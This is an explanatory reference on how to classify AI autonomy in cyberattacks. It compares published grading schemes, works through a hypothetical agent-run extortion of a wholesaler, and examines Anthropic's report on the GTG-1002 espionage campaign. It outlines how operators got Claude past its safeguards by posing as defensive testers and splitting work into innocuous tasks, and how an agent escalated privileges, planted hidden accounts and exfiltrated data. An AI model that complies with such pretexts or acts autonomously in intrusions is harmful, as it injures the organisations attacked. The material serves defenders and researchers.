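# Hybrid and fully autonomous AI cyberattacks: how to classify the degree of AI autonomy

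## Which parts of a cyberattack can be handed to AI

A cyberattack is an unauthorized attempt to break into or disrupt computer systems. Attackers now use artificial intelligence for part of this work, chiefly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text and computer code in response to instructions. Their use ranges from a person asking a model for a script and doing the rest by hand to software finding a way in and stealing the data without a person operating it.

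In an *AI-assisted attack*, people carry out the attack and use AI for particular tasks, such as writing code or deceptive emails. In an *AI-orchestrated attack*, people set the goal and approve some steps, while AI plans and executes most of the rest. Both are *hybrid attacks*, because people and AI share the work. In a *fully autonomous attack*, no person makes or approves any decision between launch and outcome, though a person may well have set the goal for ordinary reasons. The person or group that runs an attack is its *operator*.

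These definitions turn on decisions, and a single attack contains a great many of them, so it helps to take one apart.

### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a dental-supplies wholesaler with eighty employees. It first reads the company's website, job adverts and employees' public profiles (reconnaissance). Then it sends the bookkeeper an email that imitates a supplier, and she types her password into a fake login page (initial access). Her account gives access to very little, so the group looks around the network, obtains an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and moves from her laptop to the server that holds the customer records (lateral movement). It copies the records, locks the originals and demands payment. Throughout the attack, the group tries to make its activity look like normal office traffic.

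Defenders have a shared vocabulary for such steps in ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. A tactic is what MITRE calls the "why" of an action, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is the method. The false email to the bookkeeper, for example, is a technique, and the tactic behind it is initial access. The part of the catalogue that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Older texts count 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a study from early 2024, uses only five phases: reconnaissance, gaining access, moving deeper into the network, impact, and evasion of defences.

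Attackers hand some of these stages to AI more often than others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK's categories to classify the activity of 832 accounts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. 574 of them (69 per cent) had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it for lateral movement. In the wholesaler's case, developing tools would mean asking a model to write the program that locks the files, and lateral movement would mean having a model find its way to the server. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail to classify. It excludes people who used other companies' models or ran one on their own machines.

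The low figure for lateral movement also reflects how attackers usually use AI, not what AI can do. In early 2024, DFRLab saw no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without a person, but that finding is now out of date. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

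### Agents and scaffolds

A language model alone only produces text. To act on a network, it has to be part of an *agent*, which runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. The operator gives the agent a goal. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. Inside the wholesaler's network, an agent might list the machines it can reach and start with the one whose name suggests invoices.

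Happe and colleagues describe an agentic hacking tool as a model plus a *scaffold*, which is the code, tools and instructions around the model. A statement about what "the AI" did in an attack is therefore about the combination of the two. The scaffold typically behaves the same way each time, but the model does not, so two runs with the same goal can take different courses. An operator can also put a newer model into an old scaffold. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one research prototype, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025.

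People also build decisions into the scaffold. They can restrict the agent to a list of addresses or make it wait for approval before it copies any files. An investigator who recovers only the model's output may miss these choices.

Using an agent doesn't prove that the operator handed over much of the attack. Four in five of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool, but most of that use was for preparation.

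### Automation and autonomy

An *automated* system carries out steps fixed in advance without human action, while an *autonomous* system chooses its own steps in response to what it finds. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes this distinction from robotics, where the standard example of automation is a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. The paper's equivalent in security is the older kind of vulnerability scanner, which crawls a website and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws. An agent can instead decide which parts of the site look promising, write its own test and interpret the result.

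The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet on 25 January 2003, shows how far automation can go without autonomy. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four English sentences. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), it exploited a single flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine then sent copies of the worm to randomly generated internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

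Slammer spread without human direction after its release, but it did not adapt to what it encountered. It sent out copies without needing a reply and kept sending them to machines that were immune or already infected. Its author had also made two mistakes in the random number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet's addresses. No copy could detect the fault or work around it. A human attacker or an AI agent might have noticed the problem and changed the method.

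Not everyone uses "autonomous" in this way. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) repeats an observation by two of its contributors that cyber tools have "an inherent tendency towards autonomous functionality" because people program them ahead of time. Mayoral-Vilches treats steps programmed ahead of time as the defining feature of automation. The lawyers are asking whether a person gave instructions while the operation ran, whereas the roboticist is asking whether the machine adapted. Both questions matter for classifying an attack, and mistaking an answer to one for an answer to the other causes a good deal of confusion.

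### Five roles

What an operator can hand over comes down to five roles:

- setting the objective
- choosing targets
- planning the next step
- executing it
- checking results and deciding whether to go on

This is a working list of roles made for this reference, not a published standard. ATT&CK's stages describe what happens in an attack, while the roles describe who or what decides and acts. The last three roles recur at every stage.

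The group attacking the wholesaler could hand over more or less of the work to AI. In the first version, the group asks a model to write the false email and the file-locking program, and does everything else itself. In the second, an agent works its way through the network but stops twice for approval, before it takes over the administrator's account and before it copies the records. In the third, the group enters the wholesaler's name and the kind of data it wants, then starts the agent, which copies the records to the group's server overnight without further instructions.

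| Role | AI writes email and program | Agent with two approvals | Agent left alone | Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People | People | People | Unknown author |
| Choosing targets | People | People | People | Random numbers |
| Planning the next step | People | Agent | Agent | Nobody (fixed in the code) |
| Executing it | People, with AI-written material | Agent | Agent | Worm |
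| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | People | Agent, with people at two points | Agent | Nobody |
| Kind of attack | AI-assisted | AI-orchestrated | Fully autonomous | Automated, without AI |

In the third version, people choose the target and the agent does the planning, execution and checking. The attack still counts as fully autonomous because the group chose the target before launch and decided nothing afterwards. Slammer also technically meets that definition, since no person intervened after its release. But Slammer involves no planning or checking, which is why those two entries read "Nobody", while the agent takes over both tasks from people.

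The roles can also shift during an attack. Suppose the agent finds a password for a delivery company's system on the wholesaler's server and uses it. The agent has now chosen a target that the group never named. A percentage such as the "80 to 90 per cent" of a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic credited to AI would not reveal such a change.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common way to describe the human's role comes from weapons policy. A person is *in the loop* if they approve each key step, *on the loop* if they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the original military definitions, from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Once activated, a weapon with the human out of the loop can "select and engage targets without further intervention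 by a human operator". With the human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt it. With the human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The department expressly left cyberspace capabilities out of the directive, so applying these terms to hacking is an analogy. The Congressional Research Service lists "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, with the human in the loop, because a person picks the target, even though the missile does the rest. By the same logic, the group that went to bed was also in the loop, which seems wrong. The analogy is weak here because little remains to be decided once a missile has its target, while most decisions in an intrusion come after the choice of target, such as which account to use, which server to open and whether to stop. Choosing targets is therefore only one of the five roles here.

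An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, suggests dropping the loop language even for weapons, because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. Hacking tools give some support to that complaint. XBOW, a commercial system that searches for security flaws, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of such flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous" and said that it needed no human input. Yet their own security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, as Mayoral-Vilches points out. He holds that any point at which a person can veto the result keeps that person in the loop, even if the review comes later. (He develops a similar tool himself, and so has a stake in how people describe XBOW.)

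His rule is too broad for classifying attacks. XBOW's reviewers decided which findings to report after the system had finished testing. The criminals' equivalent would be reading the stolen records after the theft. Whether that counts as taking part depends on where the attack ends. If the outcome is the theft, the group took no part because it was asleep throughout, but if the outcome is the ransom payment, and people set the sum and negotiate, the attack is a hybrid. Anyone who calls an attack fully autonomous should say which outcome they mean.

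Human approval may also mean less than it seems to. Happe and colleagues describe the human in the loop as a protection against accidents by well-meaning users, but a criminal can approve every step. They also warn that people tend to go along with a machine's judgment. If an operator presses "yes" forty times without reading, the log will record forty human approvals, but it is doubtful that the operator decided anything.

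### Sophistication, speed and harm

Technical sophistication is a poor guide to an attack's autonomy, though people often infer one from the other. Slammer ran without any operator, yet Moore and colleagues called it "very simple". A skilled team can also steer a very intricate attack by hand at every step. Guru and colleagues scored each account in Anthropic's data for risk, combining the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score. These are a company's own scores of its own users, and they measure risk rather than autonomy, but the weak correlation is evidence against treating skill as a stand-in for how much the AI contributed.

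Speed and scale are also poor measures of autonomy. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, an earlier worm that also scanned at random, took about 37 minutes to double, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines, compared with at least 75,000 for Slammer. Slammer was faster because it was small and did not wait for replies, but neither worm had more freedom of choice than the other. An agent that spends three days inside one small company and makes every decision there itself is far more autonomous than either.

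Slammer carried no malicious payload, but its flood of traffic alone caused cancelled flights and cash-machine failures and disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Moore and colleagues judged that a malicious payload would probably have made the effects far worse. Such a payload would have changed the damage but not the worm's degree of autonomy.

### Who uses the classification

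Defenders need to know whether an attack pauses for human decisions, because a pause gives them time to respond. Slammer gave them no such time. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Investigators need to know who decided what before they can assign responsibility. Happe and colleagues argue that people who delegate actions remain responsible for those that are foreseeable, though makers of models and tools may share responsibility. Liivoja and Väljataga discuss the responsibility of states, individuals and commanders in separate chapters. People who set safety thresholds, the levels of ability at which an AI system needs stronger safeguards, also need this classification. DFRLab recommended that tests of leading models assess cyber risk by attack phase, attacker type and level of autonomy, since a model that can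 draft a good phishing email requires different precautions from one that can run an entire intrusion.

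## The published classification schemes and what each one measures

Several published schemes grade AI's role in hacking, and they can give quite different results for the same attack, mainly because they measure different things. One grades tools by what they can do alone, another sorts attacks by how the attackers used AI, and a third grades research systems by how much freedom their designers gave them. There is also a score for how dangerous the attackers are.

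The word "autonomy" had no settled meaning in this field even before language models arrived. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs found and repaired software flaws without human help and attacked each other's machines. Ko (2020) started from that contest in *Cyber Autonomy*, but wrote that autonomy "is not full automation, but more of a man-machine symbiosis". His scheme for cyber defence has four phases of maturity. At full autonomy, ordinary users can plan their own protection and have tools carry it out, without relying on an expert. Users therefore make more decisions than before at the top of Ko's scheme, whereas people make fewer or none at the top of the newer scales.

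### A scale borrowed from self-driving cars

In June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches turned his distinction between automation and autonomy into a six-level scale. He adapted it from SAE J3016, a standard that grades cars from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car needs no steering wheel. He grades security tools by which of four tasks they can do by themselves: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them, and mitigating them by proposing or applying a fix.

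| Level | What the system does alone | What people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no tools | Nothing | Everything | None in practice |
| 1: manual tools | Runs the commands that people give it | Make every decision | Metasploit, Nmap |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Plans | Carry out and supervise every action | PentestGPT |
| 3: semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations | Handle unusual cases, validate results, decide on fixes | AutoPT, VulnBot |
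| 4: "cybersecurity AIs" | Plans, scans, exploits and mitigates | Oversee the work | CAI |
| 5: autonomous | All of this, in all conditions | Nothing | None |

Nmap maps the machines on a network, and Metasploit is a toolkit for exploiting known flaws. PentestGPT, AutoPT and VulnBot are AI systems for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open-source framework that Mayoral-Vilches helped build. Level 0 is empty because even a command-line terminal counts as a tool.

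The scale is better suited to selling testing tools than to classifying attacks. The four jobs at Level 4 are those at Level 3 plus mitigation, and criminals have no reason to repair the systems they break into. An extortion gang's agent could get into a company, find the customer records and copy them without any help, and still be rated Level 3.

Level 5 causes a different problem, because it describes a system's general ability rather than a single attack. A Level 5 system must handle every security task in all conditions. An agent that fails to break into nine companies and then breaks into a tenth without help is nowhere near that level, but the tenth company has suffered a fully autonomous attack. Mayoral-Vilches wrote that no Level 5 system existed and that the level might remain theoretical. Even if that still holds, it doesn't show that fully autonomous attacks are impossible or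 rare.

His own concern is marketing. He argues that most tools sold as autonomous belong at Levels 3 and 4, and that buyers who believe the label may stop supervising a tool just when it needs supervision. His main example is XBOW, which has human reviewers as well as automatic checks called validators. For instance, when the system reports that a web page will run code planted by an attacker, a validator opens the page in a browser to see whether the code runs. Sometimes a second language model checks the first one's answer.

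Mayoral-Vilches regards the validators as scripted tests, which reduce false alarms but can't settle a case nobody foresaw. That seems right for the browser check but less convincing for the second model, which doesn't follow a fixed script and does some of the checking a person would otherwise do.

He also counts it against XBOW that people wrote its instructions, built its tools and guided its decision logic. But people build every program, so by this argument all software would be semi-autonomous. The definition of a fully autonomous attack avoids this problem by counting only decisions made between launch and outcome. For example, an instruction to always look for invoices first is part of the agent's design if a programmer builds it in before launch, but it counts as a decision in the attack if the programmer gives it during the break-in.

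His complaint about evidence is harder to answer. He writes that companies tend to publish edited accounts of their tools' successes without the raw inputs or reasoning steps, so an outsider can't tell how much a person helped. He wants complete logs that others can reproduce.

Two further rules connect the scale to the loop terms from weapons policy. A system that has to wait for a person's click can reach Level 3 at most, and a system can't reach Level 5 if there is any point at which a person can veto the result. Level 4 would then suit a system with a human on the loop, meaning a person who watches but doesn't have to approve each step. Level 4 therefore has two tests, one for mitigation and one for supervision. An unsupervised attack agent that repairs nothing easily passes the supervision test but fails the mitigation test.

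The definitions also changed within months. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, October 2025) kept the six level numbers but reworded the levels. Level 1, which had covered ordinary tools without AI, became basic AI assistance such as filtering alerts. At Level 2, the AI had only planned, while people did the rest. It can now scan for vulnerabilities by itself under supervision, although the table in the same document still shows Level 2 systems as unable to scan. The document also lists "CAI autonomous system" as an example of AI working as an independent agent but elsewhere calls CAI semi-autonomous, even though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues campaign for careful use of the word "autonomous".

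### Sorting attacks by how people used AI

Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, published in 2026 by the security company's research team, classifies attacks instead of tools. Its scheme has one branch for attacks on AI systems and another for attacks that use AI. The second branch has three main categories, which Sophos describes as "a gradient of autonomy".

- In an *AI-generated* attack, a model produces something, such as code, a fake website or a deceptive message, and a person takes over from there.
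- In an *AI-augmented* attack, a model improves an existing capability "at runtime", meaning while the attack is under way.
- In an *AI-orchestrated* attack, AI performs the actions with minimal human involvement, "but a degree of initiation/oversight". Typically a person sets a goal and an agent carries out the steps.

Sophos also compares the gradient to driving a car. At one end a person drives with the AI in the passenger seat, in the middle the two share responsibility, and at the other end the AI drives while the person sets the destination.

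None of the three categories is reserved for attacks that run without a person. The attack on the wholesaler is AI-orchestrated whether the group leaves its agent alone overnight or the agent stops twice for approval. Sophos says the taxonomy is unfinished and that it might have to add a class for autonomous reconnaissance.

The omission matters less for Sophos's purpose, which is to help defenders label new incidents quickly. Sophos notes that an agent may run the whole intrusion or take over only after a person has broken in, and that the consequences for defence are similar in both cases. Still, defenders can't tell from the label "AI-orchestrated" whether the attack pauses for human approval, and so whether they have time to respond.

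The middle category, "AI-augmented", is defined by when the model runs rather than by how much AI is involved, so it is less of a midpoint than the car comparison suggests. Sophos includes fraudsters who clone a voice or swap a face during a live call. Someone who phones the wholesaler's bookkeeper in her boss's voice still chooses the victim, the story and when to ask for money, so this fraud is close to the human end of the range. The category also includes malware that gets commands from a language model after reaching the victim's computer. A person may have no say in which commands run, so this malware may be close to the autonomous end.

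Grouping them is useful to defenders because a model that runs during the attack makes the attacker's behaviour harder to predict from a file, but may also leave traces they can notice, such as a connection to an AI provider. For defenders, knowing when the model ran is more useful than knowing who was in charge.

Sophos also lists the intrusions into Mexican government bodies under both AI-generated and AI-orchestrated. Both labels can be correct, since an operator can have a model write tools and then let an agent use them. A Sophos label therefore fits part of an attack better than a whole campaign. Anyone who counts "AI-orchestrated attacks" from such labels first has to decide whether one orchestrated stage is enough for an attack to count.

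### Two meanings of "Level 3"

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an academic review of 274 papers on AI agents and security, uses another numbered scale, from 0 to 3. At Level 0 a system only makes recommendations, and at Level 1 it assists a human operator. At Level 2 it carries out parts of the work independently but needs approval at critical points. At Level 3 it plans, reasons and acts from end to end "with minimal or no human intervention".

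Of 47 systems built only for offence, 39 (83 per cent) were rated Level 3, five Level 2, three Level 1 and none Level 0. Of 35 defensive systems, five (14 per cent) reached Level 3.

Both schemes put VulnBot at Level 3, but they define that level differently, so a reader who knows the car-based scale could easily misread the result. In Mayoral-Vilches's scheme, Level 3 means that VulnBot can run an attack sequence in a well-defined situation but needs a person to handle unusual cases and validate what it finds. In the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, Level 3 is the top of the scale and means that VulnBot needs little or no human involvement. The two sources differ more on PentestGPT. Mayoral-Vilches puts it at Level 2, where a person must carry out every action, while the survey names it as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous execution.

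The schemes' level numbers measure different properties. Shahriar and colleagues say that their levels describe how much authority a system is designed to have, not how capable its model is. A Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action beforehand. In the wholesaler attack, removing the approval step from the scaffold would move the agent from Level 2 to Level 3 without making it better at hacking. An unsupervised agent is at Level 3 even if it is incompetent.

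The figure of 39 out of 47 shows what researchers choose to build. It doesn't measure how often the systems succeed or what share of real attacks run without people. These agents often work in sandboxes, closed test environments where a mistake harms nobody, whereas a company that lets an agent disconnect its own servers takes a real risk. Shahriar and colleagues partly explain the gap between offence and defence by this difference. They also report that 17 per cent of the offensive systems keep some form of human approval, but they derive this figure from the levels by assuming that every system below Level 3 has an approval step, so it only restates the 39 out of 47.

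The meaning of "end to end" also depends on where the task ends. By Shahriar and colleagues' count, 52 of the papers cover vulnerability discovery and 50 cover exploitation, but only 13 cover what happens after a break-in. Three cover exfiltration (removing stolen data) and two cover persistence (keeping access for later). Many of these systems could complete their assigned task alone but carry out only the first half of the wholesaler attack.

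*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent, instead of using a single scale. The other four are interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory and intent over time. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The Slammer worm would rate high on autonomy and low on adaptation. A five-part profile records both ratings, though it is harder to summarise than a single rating such as "Level 3".

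### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

The largest of these datasets comes from Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which also supplied the figures on attack stages in the previous section. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 kinds of technique.

Most accounts used the model to prepare attacks. The most common specific use was writing malware, which 560 accounts (67.3 per cent) did, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study. The figure of 69 per cent for developing attack tools is slightly higher because it includes tools other than malware. Only 6.5 per cent of accounts used the model for lateral movement.

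These percentages count accounts, not the share of an attack that AI carried out. A person who had Claude write one file-locking program and a person who had it write fifty would each add one account to the 67.3 per cent. The 13,873 observations don't seem to measure the amount of work either. They average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, which suggests that each technique counted about once per account, however often the person used it.

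Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds three signals (threat profile, the model's contribution, and observed or potential impact), whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Suppose, as an invented example, that each signal runs from 0 to 10. A user with obvious criminal intent scores 8, the model's help in writing working malware scores 7, and impact scores 0 because no victim has turned up. Multiplication gives 8 × 7 × 0 = 0, so the user appears harmless. Addition gives 15 out of 30, enough to attract attention. Multiplication would also give 0 for a curious beginner who has no bad intent but ends up with code that could spread by itself, while addition would still give a positive score. A high score shows how concerning a case is, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge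 that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

That is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it doesn't measure autonomy. Two of the three signals concern who the attackers are and what damage they could do. The third, the model's contribution, is more closely related to autonomy, but a model can contribute a great deal without deciding anything. If it writes the one piece of code that a spy agency's hackers couldn't write themselves, its contribution is large even though people run the whole operation. Those hackers could score higher than a teenager whose agent broke into a small business entirely by itself.

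The study's most useful result for classification is that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation. Technical skill was about as poor a guide to the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques each and the most skilled about 20. A long list of techniques once suggested an experienced team, but a beginner with an AI model can now produce one.

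The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI did most of the work. The group received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to its scaffold, which let the model link many stages of an attack and carry them out itself.

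They are probably right that the scaffold set this group apart, but the score of 100 can't prove it. GTG-1002 also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have raised its threat and impact signals even if people had typed every command.

Anthropic concludes that attacks are becoming more autonomous, but its evidence is mixed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the study year to 56 per cent in the second. Use of the model to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent, which suggests that attackers are using AI later in their attacks. Later use doesn't necessarily mean more autonomy, because a person can ask a chatbot for help at every step inside a network and still make every decision. Guru and colleagues also report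 that the concentration of AI use in the early stages stayed stable over the year, and that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

Anthropic chose the accounts, summarised them, designed the score and applied it, partly with the same kind of safety classifiers that flag misuse. Outsiders can't rescore the accounts from the published totals. Because the study left out accounts with too little detail, it may also over-represent busy users compared with people who asked for a single script. Anthropic's records cover only work done with its own products, so if an attacker had Claude write a program and then ran the intrusion by hand or with another company's model, much of the attack would be missing. Comparisons within the sample still have some value, but 6.5 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of attackers in general who let AI move through a network.

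### What ATT&CK left out

All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category. But Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue had no identifier for the behaviour they considered most important: AI orchestrating a whole attack, deciding in real time where to go next, directing execution without human intervention, and selecting targets autonomously.

The gap exists because an ATT&CK technique describes an action, and most actions look the same whoever chose them. Logging in to the wholesaler's server with a stolen password is the same technique whether a criminal types the password or an agent finds it and decides to try it. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that can be applied alongside the existing ones, so that an investigator could record both the login and that an agent chose it. Anthropic is discussing such changes with MITRE.

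MITRE has since added entries on AI, but it isn't clear that they fill this gap. Its release summary for version 20, which appeared in October, announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks and an entry for the Mexican breach, which it calls "AI-assisted". The summary doesn't mention orchestration or an agent choosing targets, and "AI-enabled" could equally describe a person asking a model for a script. Anthropic used version 18 of the catalogue, which predates the split of Defense Evasion, so the study's totals by tactic no longer match the current version. Citations of Anthropic's finding should therefore include the version number.

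MITRE also maintains a separate catalogue, ATLAS, and MITRE (2026) reports expanding its coverage of AI agents and language models. The expansion is of limited help here because, as Sophos points out, ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data or hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. It only marginally covers attacks carried out by an AI agent.

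### One attack under every scheme

The differences are easiest to see with a single case, the agent that steals the wholesaler's customer records. In one version, the agent stops twice for approval, and both times a member of the group reads the request and agrees. In the other, the group has removed the two stops. Everything else is the same, and the agent steals the records in both versions.

| Scheme | Agent stops twice | Agent never stops |
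|---|---|---|
| Terms used in this reference | AI-orchestrated | Fully autonomous |
| Mayoral-Vilches, June 2025 | Level 3 | Level 3 by its jobs, Level 4 by its supervision |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Sophos | AI-orchestrated | AI-orchestrated |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| ARiES | A risk score, with no level of autonomy | A risk score, possibly higher |
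| ATT&CK techniques, apart from any AI entries | A list of actions | The same list |

The range is "4 or 5" in the October version because the wording of Level 5 changed. It used to require a system to cope with all conditions, but now requires only that the system operate "completely independently", which the agent did for one night.

If a news report called this "a Level 3 attack", readers couldn't tell whether people had approved the crucial steps. The Sophos label and the list of techniques stay the same with or without those approvals, even though they are the only difference between a hybrid attack and a fully autonomous one.

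If the group sent the same agent, with the same two stops, into a hospital instead of the wholesaler, the possible harm would be much greater and the ARiES score would probably rise. The levels of autonomy would stay the same, because the agent would decide no more than it did at the wholesaler.

The schemes are also hard to apply when an agent picks a new victim, such as the delivery company whose password it found. Neither numbered scale rates the choice of targets separately, so the agent's level need not change. In the Sophos comparison, the person sets the destination, but here the agent has added its own. Of the approaches discussed, only the list of five roles and the categories Guru and colleagues propose adding to ATT&CK would record this as a distinct change.

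An investigator at the wholesaler would struggle to fill in most of the table. The server's logs could show the logins, the copied files and perhaps a twenty-minute gap before the copying began, but not whether someone spent that time reading the agent's request or the agent was just slow. The approvals happened on the group's side, so evidence of them would have to come from the group's own machines or from the company that supplied the model.

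## The 2025 espionage campaign reported as 80 to 90 per cent automated

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days, the team traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them and notified organisations that had been attacked. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is the main source on the case. As the supplier of the AI model, Anthropic could see parts of the attack that the victims couldn't.

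Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. China's Foreign Ministry rejected this as an "accusation made without evidence", according to the news site The Debrief. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets.

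Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware or deceptive emails. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to write scripts faster. He called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen", but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

### What the operators did and what the model did

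The operators built a scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework, around Claude Code. It used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software, to link Claude to ordinary penetration-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked harmless by itself. It also tracked progress, moved each attack from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of what looks like the model's initiative may therefore have come from software that people wrote beforehand. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive".

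Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, the operators chose an organisation and entered it into the framework. Because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, they got it to take part by claiming to be employees of legitimate security firms and telling it that it was helping with defensive tests.

Claude did nearly all of the next phase, reconnaissance. It listed the targets' systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses, working on several organisations at once. According to Klein, Claude then sent its findings back to a person and did not start testing for a way in until that person had reviewed them.

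In the third phase Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it. In one example from the report, Claude's part of the work, including the break-in, took one to four hours. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. By then Claude had already made the first unauthorised test of the victim's systems, trying its code on the target and receiving a response that confirmed the flaw was usable.

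The fourth phase involved collecting passwords and other credentials and moving through the victim's network. Anthropic gives two versions of the human role. In its overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In its description of the phase, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". The second version leaves far more choices to the model, because it would need no approval to open a server that nobody had marked as sensitive.

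Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. In its example, Claude logged in to a database, identified the accounts with the most privileges, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. This took two to six hours. The operator stepped in only at the end, for five to twenty minutes, to approve what the group would take. By then, Claude had already created the hidden account and downloaded the data to what Anthropic calls a "local system". If that system belonged to the attackers, the data was stolen before the operator approved it. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists the step as preparing data before removing it. If that is correct, the operator still controlled whether the data left the network.

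In the last phase Claude wrote up the attack, listing systems, credentials and stolen data. This made it easier for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams, but doesn't describe what those teams did.

In explaining why Anthropic suspected China, Klein said the usage logs showed activity mostly between 9am and 6pm, none at weekends and apparently none on a Chinese holiday. These hours are also evidence about autonomy. An agent can run at night and at weekends, so an operation that stops at those times probably depends on people. Runs of one to six hours would fit into a working day, with a person there to start each one and read the result.

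### What the percentage counts

The report's best-known claim is that "the AI executed approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". Anthropic has expressed the figure in several other ways. Two come from the sworn congressional testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. He testified on 17 December 2025, and the transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

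| Where the figure appears | Wording | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, report summary | "80-90% of tactical operations" | Actions |
| Anthropic, report text | "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work" | Work below the level of strategy |
| Anthropic, on the human share | "10 to 20 percent of total effort" | All work, including strategy |
| Anthropic, blog post | "80-90% of the campaign" | Everything |
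| Graham, written testimony | "80 to 90 percent of the CCP-backed campaign tasks" | Tasks |
| Graham, spoken testimony | "80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans to do" | Human labour replaced |

If Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, people did the rest of it and all of the strategic work, so their share of the total should be more than 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work, publish totals for either side or explain how it counted work that a person and the model did together. It says only that the estimate rests on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns".

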